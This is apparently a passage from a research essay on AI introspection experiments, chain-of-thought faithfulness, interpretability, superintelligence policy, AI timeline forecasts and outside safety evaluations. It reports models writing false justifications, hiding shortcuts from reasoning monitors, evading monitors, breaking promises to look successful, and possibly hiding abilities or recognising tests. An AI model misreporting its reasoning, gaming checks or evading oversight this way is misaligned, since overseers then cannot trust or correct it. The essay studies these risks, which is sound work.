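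A developer may not care whether a model's accurate report of its reasons comes from introspection or common sense. The source matters if she wants to rely on such reports when the model's reasons are unusual, because common sense will then suggest the wrong reasons.

### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey does this with a method called concept injection. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text, layer by layer. The steps are:

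1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it:

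   new activations = old activations + *α* × bread vector

Here *α* sets the strength of the injection.
4. Count the trial as a success if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the word.

The order in step 4 matters because the injection also makes the model more likely to talk about bread. If the model mentioned bread first, it could infer from its own output that something was wrong.

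Lindsey tried 50 words on a range of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

When the injection was weak, the model usually noticed nothing. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, it denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated its answers. With the "dust" vector, for example, it reported seeing a speck of dust. The model also did much worse if nobody had told it about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

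Even a successful answer may be partly invented. Models often added that the thought felt intrusive or overly intense, but the experiment can't show whether anything inside them matched these descriptions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the bread vector into its activations from before the answer, it tended to say that it had meant the word. The model therefore seems to check what it was representing earlier, and altering those representations can lead it to give a wrong answer.

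### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Injections may simply push models towards answering "yes", and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models. Its control used the same injected vectors with other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised the probability of "yes" as much for these questions as for the question about injected thoughts.

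Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated his main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. They scored detecting a thought separately from naming it, and counted only coherent answers or refusals to introspect.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
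|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming rate at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False detections without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever thought the researchers had injected. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when the researchers simply asked it to name a word. If the models could tell roughly what the injected thought was about, their wrong guesses should have been close to the right answer, such as "snow" for "frost".

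A model may also name the right concept without detecting it, because the injection steers it towards the word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the concept far less often when the injection had been in a later layer. The timing of guesses also fits this explanation. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones took up to about 43 words, perhaps because the injection needed time to push the model away from "apple".

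Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, and suggest that in both cases a real signal that something is unusual comes with a made-up explanation of what it is. The comparison fits the people who took a dummy pill before electric shocks, because they felt real symptoms and explained their behaviour wrongly. It fits the stocking shoppers less well, because nothing had seemed unusual to them. Another difference is that Nisbett and Wilson thought people supply a plausible theory of what caused the signal, whereas "apple" is closer to a blind guess.

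The researchers also found that a lack of false detections without injections is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks. When they injected concepts into Qwen and asked whether another model had received an injection, Qwen answered yes at many layers as often as it did about itself. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below its detection rate at the same layers, so a bias toward answering yes doesn't explain all the apparent detections, but some of them are probably not introspection.

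Other evidence supports a real ability to detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability to a two-stage process. Some parts of the network normally produce the answer "no", but other parts, which respond to many kinds of disturbance, can switch them off. The mechanisms for naming the concept are largely separate and lie in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

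*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a newer test that avoids the "yes" bias. Researchers inject a concept at one of several places in a text and ask the model where it was injected, so a general tendency to agree doesn't help the model answer correctly. When they wrote the concept's name at that place instead of injecting it, accuracy was low, so the models weren't just picking out an odd word.

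Models may still retain some information about which concept was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the text and then stopped the injection. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the model's stored computations still distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows the injection had a lasting effect, not that the model recognised it as a thought.

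These experiments give developers little reason to trust what a model says about its motives. Detecting an injected vector is a narrow skill, and nobody injects vectors in ordinary use. If a model can detect a disturbance but can't identify it, we shouldn't expect the model to be able to explain its ordinary decisions.

### What interpretability adds

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

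The model had learned to add by practising on examples and to explain addition by reading people's explanations. Its training didn't require its explanation to match its method. Its answer was a good explanation of how to add, but it was false as an account of what the model had just done. The professor of medicine who made up diagnostic methods for his students was in a similar position, except that he knew he had made them up.

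Nobody could have discovered the mistake from the sum, since both methods give 95. Researchers had to look for patterns in the activations that correspond to steps in the calculation. They can test whether a pattern plays the role they think it does by altering it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Interpretability can also detect concepts that a model isn't writing about. Lindsey told models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As the models wrote the sentence, their activations partly matched the vector for aquariums. When he told the models not to think about aquariums, the match was weaker but still above its normal level.

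### Does written reasoning reflect the real process?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought", or have another model read it, for signs of trouble. It has an advantage over explanations given afterwards because the model can use what it writes. A person multiplying long numbers on paper relies on the digits already written, so the page shows a good deal of the calculation. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies have found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. At other times it can be a performance that continues long after the model has settled on an answer.

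The usual test is to slip a hint into a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

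A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation may still be giving its real reasons. In a 2026 paper described by Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava point out that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint that a city is Lyon might lead a model to look for French clues, and the clues it then lists could be its real reasons. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

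Researchers can test a model's explanation of a decision by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. If a model writes that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, researchers can raise the income and see whether the model now approves the loan. *Position* (2026) suggests also using such tests to train models, so that their explanations match their behavior.

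Training can make models report more of the cues that influence their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to report when a cue in the question had influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. This raised the share of influences it reported from 8% to 42%. They then rewarded the model for following new kinds of cue to wrong answers. Afterwards, only 6% of its responses exploited a cue without reporting it, compared with 88% for a model that had not been trained to report cues.

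Training can also have the opposite effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so could shape it directly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

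If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, though Google compared only two runs.

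In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google therefore avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. This may not be enough if a model can disguise its reasoning without such training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told at least 13 models to reason in a particular way, for example without using a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were under 10%. GPT-5.2 wrote "XOR" after being told to avoid it, remarked on its mistake and then wrote it four more times. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control, and thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitors when it has a reason to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

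Even honest-looking reasoning can mislead the reader. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of what another OpenAI model had done. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that nobody has published the number of records or explained the result. The reasoning may have included plausible excuses for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. In other studies, though, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

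### Who chooses the concepts?

The addition study best shows how these methods can replace reliance on the human analogy and the model's own explanation. Someone who relied on the analogy would have expected the model to carry the 1, and the model's explanation would have confirmed it. Examining the computation revealed the mistake. A model's account of itself is not an independent check on the human analogy, because the model learned from humans how minds are supposed to work.

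Researchers can measure a model's decision weights, the effect of planted hints and the steps it takes in a sum without imagining themselves as the model, but they have to decide what to measure. Plunkett and colleagues chose attributes such as ceiling height, and Turpin and colleagues knew which cues they had planted. Lederman and Mahowald's 821 concepts were all English nouns. A model might pass all these tests and still base its decisions on something nobody thought to ask about.

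In some experiments, Lindsey injected vectors into Opus 4.1 that didn't stand for any known word. Some were random, and others were ordinary concept vectors with the signs reversed. The model sometimes reported a thought and named it "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspected that it was making these names up, but he couldn't mark them right or wrong because he didn't know what the vectors meant.

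Interpretability depends less on human concepts than self-reports do, because researchers can study a pattern without having a word for it. They can remove it from the network and see which tasks the model can no longer do. If the model fails at the same kinds of task each time, they can predict the effect of removing the pattern, even if they never find out what it represents.

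## What follows for forecasting and planning?

Governments and companies have to decide which AI systems to build and allow long before interpretability researchers can fully explain them. Writers who agree that nobody could predict a superintelligence's individual actions still disagree about what to do. Some want to stop its development, while others think planning around superintelligence at all is a mistake.

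### Three policy positions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if nobody can predict whether a highly intelligent system will behave acceptably, safety researchers may need to work out how to keep people from building one. Researchers would have to separate dangerous AI research from harmless research, and governments would have to suppress the dangerous part. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any sharp test can separate the two. As precedents, they cite the political will that has greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and a project that aims to screen orders for dangerous synthetic DNA. Companies that rent out computing power could screen their customers' programs in the same way. They admit that none of the options is appealing. Effective control might require limits on personal computers or some kind of surveillance, and stricter rules give people more reason to evade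 them.

Some researchers think that training models on human feedback does essentially nothing to make them predictable, because good behaviour in training may not carry over to later use, though they don't want to discourage other safety research. Their claim is too strong for everyday requests, where such training does make a model's answers easier to predict. It is a fairer criticism when a system faces a situation unlike any in its training.

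Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want to stop the development of superintelligence, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the outcome is predictable even though the path is not. They compare people to a novice playing chess against Stockfish, who can predict that she will lose but not which moves will beat her. The novice, however, knows that the program is designed to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that training will produce goals nobody chose, and they rely on the disputed claim of instrumental convergence to conclude that a superintelligence would take resources people need to live. Their forecast therefore requires more knowledge of a superintelligence's goals than Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think anyone can have.

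The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is a system's power to change the world, which depends on both its intelligence and what people connect it to. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend policies that help society withstand many kinds of shock, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power. AI's results in mathematics don't undermine this distinction between intelligence and power, since a system that only proves theorems can't switch off a power station. The distinction is less reassuring when systems can get power that nobody meant to give them, as the agents did in the hacking incident that METR investigated.

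### Does ignorance favour either side?

If nobody can predict a superintelligence's behaviour, nobody should be confident that it will kill everyone or that it will be harmless. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this and decline to give a probability of catastrophe, yet they also say their argument gives reason to think catastrophe more likely. These positions are compatible if the argument removes a reason for optimism. In that case, only people who were counting on safety research to keep the risk low should raise their estimates.

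Ignorance about a system can affect what we should do even when it isn't evidence that the system is safe or dangerous. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy highly intelligent systems. On their view, a system that turns out to be harmless was still unsafe if nobody knew beforehand that it would be. Regulators already require drug companies to show that a new drug is safe enough, rather than having to prove the drug dangerous themselves. The argument for applying this rule to AI is that people can end an unnecessary delay but can't reverse extinction.

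A workable rule would have to accept less than certainty, and waiting has drawbacks too, such as delayed medical discoveries. A company that holds back while its rivals continue also may not make anyone safer. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise this problem and say that a ban would be useless unless all the powerful political actors agreed to it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on weaker evidence when the possible disaster is worse. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching. The paper argues that the engineers' estimates and estimates of AI risk differ only in their degree of objectivity, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either. It adds that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise, contested estimates because doing nothing is also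 a choice.

Another objection is that this principle would let anyone forbid anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works only if those estimates deserve some weight. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that they are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to base them on.

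### Allowing for a faulty model

Someone who has an estimate but doesn't fully trust it can include that doubt in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a way to do this while discussing fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They point out that a risk report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

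P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. You think there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and if it isn't, you would put the risk at 20%. Your overall estimate should be:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%

If the model gives 95% instead and you trust it equally, the answer is 80%:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.80

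Doubt about a model pulls both estimates towards the 20% fallback, so it counts against confident alarm as well as confident reassurance. But the choice of fallback doesn't affect the two equally:

| Fallback estimate | Overall risk if the model gives 1% | Overall risk if the model gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 77% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 80% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 86% |

The overall risk rises by nine percentage points in both columns. This makes the risk six times as high in the middle column but makes little difference in the last. Most of the 4.8% comes from the fallback and very little from the model, so anyone who offers a reassuring estimate has to defend a fallback as well as a model.

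The fallback is the hardest number to justify. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be for the collider. They imagine that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no good argument for such a low figure.

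Superintelligence has no past cases to count. A survey of experts could supply a number, but the experts may share the assumptions that made the model wrong. Someone who splits the probability evenly between survival and extinction gives extinction a half, but if she divides survival into flourishing and stagnation, extinction gets a third. Counting an agent's possible goals has the same problem, because the count depends on how people describe the states. It may be more honest to use a range. If a policy looks sensible whether the fallback probability is 5% or 50%, people can agree on the policy without agreeing on a number.

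The 80% figure also needs support. Ord and colleagues describe an argument for the safety of another accelerator, with about 30 steps and an estimated risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the argument, although the corrected estimate was still very low. Arguments about AI have fewer exact calculations and more disputed concepts, so even 80% may be too high.

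Independent arguments can reduce the problem. According to known physics, any tiny black holes from the collider should evaporate. Even if that is wrong, dense stars still exist, and cosmic rays would already have destroyed them if such black holes grew quickly. Both arguments would have to fail before this kind of disaster became plausible. Two arguments that AI is safe give much less protection if both assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

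### Forecasting by analogy and by trend

Forecasters who rely on human analogy expect a machine with one human ability to have the others that usually accompany it in people, which is how Hofstadter went wrong about chess. Forecasters can instead measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. For example, METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. If this "time horizon" were eight hours and doubled every six months, it would reach 32 hours in a year. Making this prediction requires no knowledge of how the model thinks.

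Time horizons still involve a comparison with humans, because they are measured in human working time. Forecasters also have to decide which time horizon would have a particular effect in the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, first used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it isn't clear which time horizon corresponds to this point, or whether any finite one does. They added that people disagree about how much the trend will steepen, which can lead to vastly different dates.

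The forecasters therefore added other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate the gain over working without AI. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and that gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. This measure is closer to what the forecasters want to predict, but it is hard to measure accurately. In METR's earlier trial, programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

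When a forecast is about something measurable, people can also find out how wrong it was. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. By July 2026, new data had raised that figure to about 75%.

### The November 2026 update

The scenario had been too fast, but the group's later forecasts were too slow. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change.

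They forecast when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

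A METR study of Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data from about 11 weeks of access and interviewed employees. METR found that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

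Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
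| Extend self-reported gains in productivity from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each gain in general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's earlier model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic or METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress, so an error in that evidence could affect them all. Lifland and colleagues warn that the self-reported gains may be too high. They also examined why their earlier model had been so wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. This is a reason to trust their new forecast less, even after they adjusted it to fit the evidence.

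Outsiders can't examine much of that evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. A sceptic of rapid acceleration complained that the report left out too much.

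In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi objects instead that METR's result should not have surprised people, because AI companies had already been reporting rapid acceleration. But *Quickly, There's No Time*, also by thezvi, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal. It recommends plans that would work if the decisive events came in 2027 and would not collapse if they came later.

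Future trends may also be harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A test can't distinguish two models that both solve nearly everything on it, and harder tests take longer to build and to try out on people.

Even if a trend accurately predicts what AI can do, we can't use it to predict what AI will try to do. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to give a Superhuman AI Researcher the right goals, a judgement that their extrapolations neither support nor undermine.

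### Checking results

People can sometimes use the work of a system they don't understand by checking the result. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can quickly confirm that every row, column and box contains each number once. Similarly, a small program checked the Riemann proof before anyone had understood it.

This works when people can state exactly what they want and the result can't do harm before they check it. For a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but they don't have to understand the steps that follow. For most other tasks, nobody can write down everything that counts as success. A program that passes every test may still contain a hidden way in for intruders. A two-year clinical trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure even if nobody knows how, but it won't reveal a side effect that takes ten years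 to appear.

A capable system may also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing what people wanted. If developers had checked only whether o3 completed its tasks, its broken promises would have made it look more successful. They could add a check for broken promises only if they had thought of that possibility.

### Extrapolating in small steps

Developers can also avoid large jumps in capability. If they release a system slightly more capable than the last one and watch it closely, they may be able to predict its behaviour from its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's new models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning dangerous goals or tendencies that nobody has detected. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about an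 earlier model, acknowledges that the evaluators would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

Only a very long record without disasters can show that a risk is very small. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of no disasters in 3,000 releases. No company has released nearly that many similar models, and a new model differs from its predecessors in ways that may matter. Millions of ordinary conversations provide more data, but little evidence of what a system would do with a rare opportunity to gain power.

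Anthropic says its assessment is limited because capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model might behave well at every step because it knows people are watching, or because it isn't yet capable enough to gain anything by behaving badly. Taking smaller steps would not reveal either problem.

Faster progress causes trouble too. If a company's models improve twice as fast, it can keep its release schedule and make the jump between releases twice as large, or keep the jumps the same size and have half as long to learn from each release. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a dangerous model could do harm before there is any public record of it.

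### Outside evaluation

A company has an incentive to believe that its own product is safe, so people may want someone else to check. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

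An assessment that might miss a danger provides only weak reassurance. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and an assessment gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe systems but also for 60% of dangerous ones. After a reassuring result, the chance of danger would still be about 14%. If the assessment gave that result for only 5% of dangerous systems, the chance would fall to about 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how often an assessment would miss a dangerous system.

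Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

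METR has previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the company's report adequately supported this. In November, METR had much greater access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk low, this time for the July models. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

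More access doesn't make evaluators fully independent. Scripps News reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Mother Jones notes that the companies still decide how much evaluators can see, and that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Laws could guarantee access, but even evaluators with full access would need a method for detecting dangerous goals.

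People can judge that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe without knowing its goals, so limited capability is one of the easier grounds for reassurance to check. A model might still hide some of its abilities. The reassurance also lasts only until the system becomes capable enough, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Once a system is that capable, people would have to rely on its goals or on safeguards, and METR found much weaker evidence for those.
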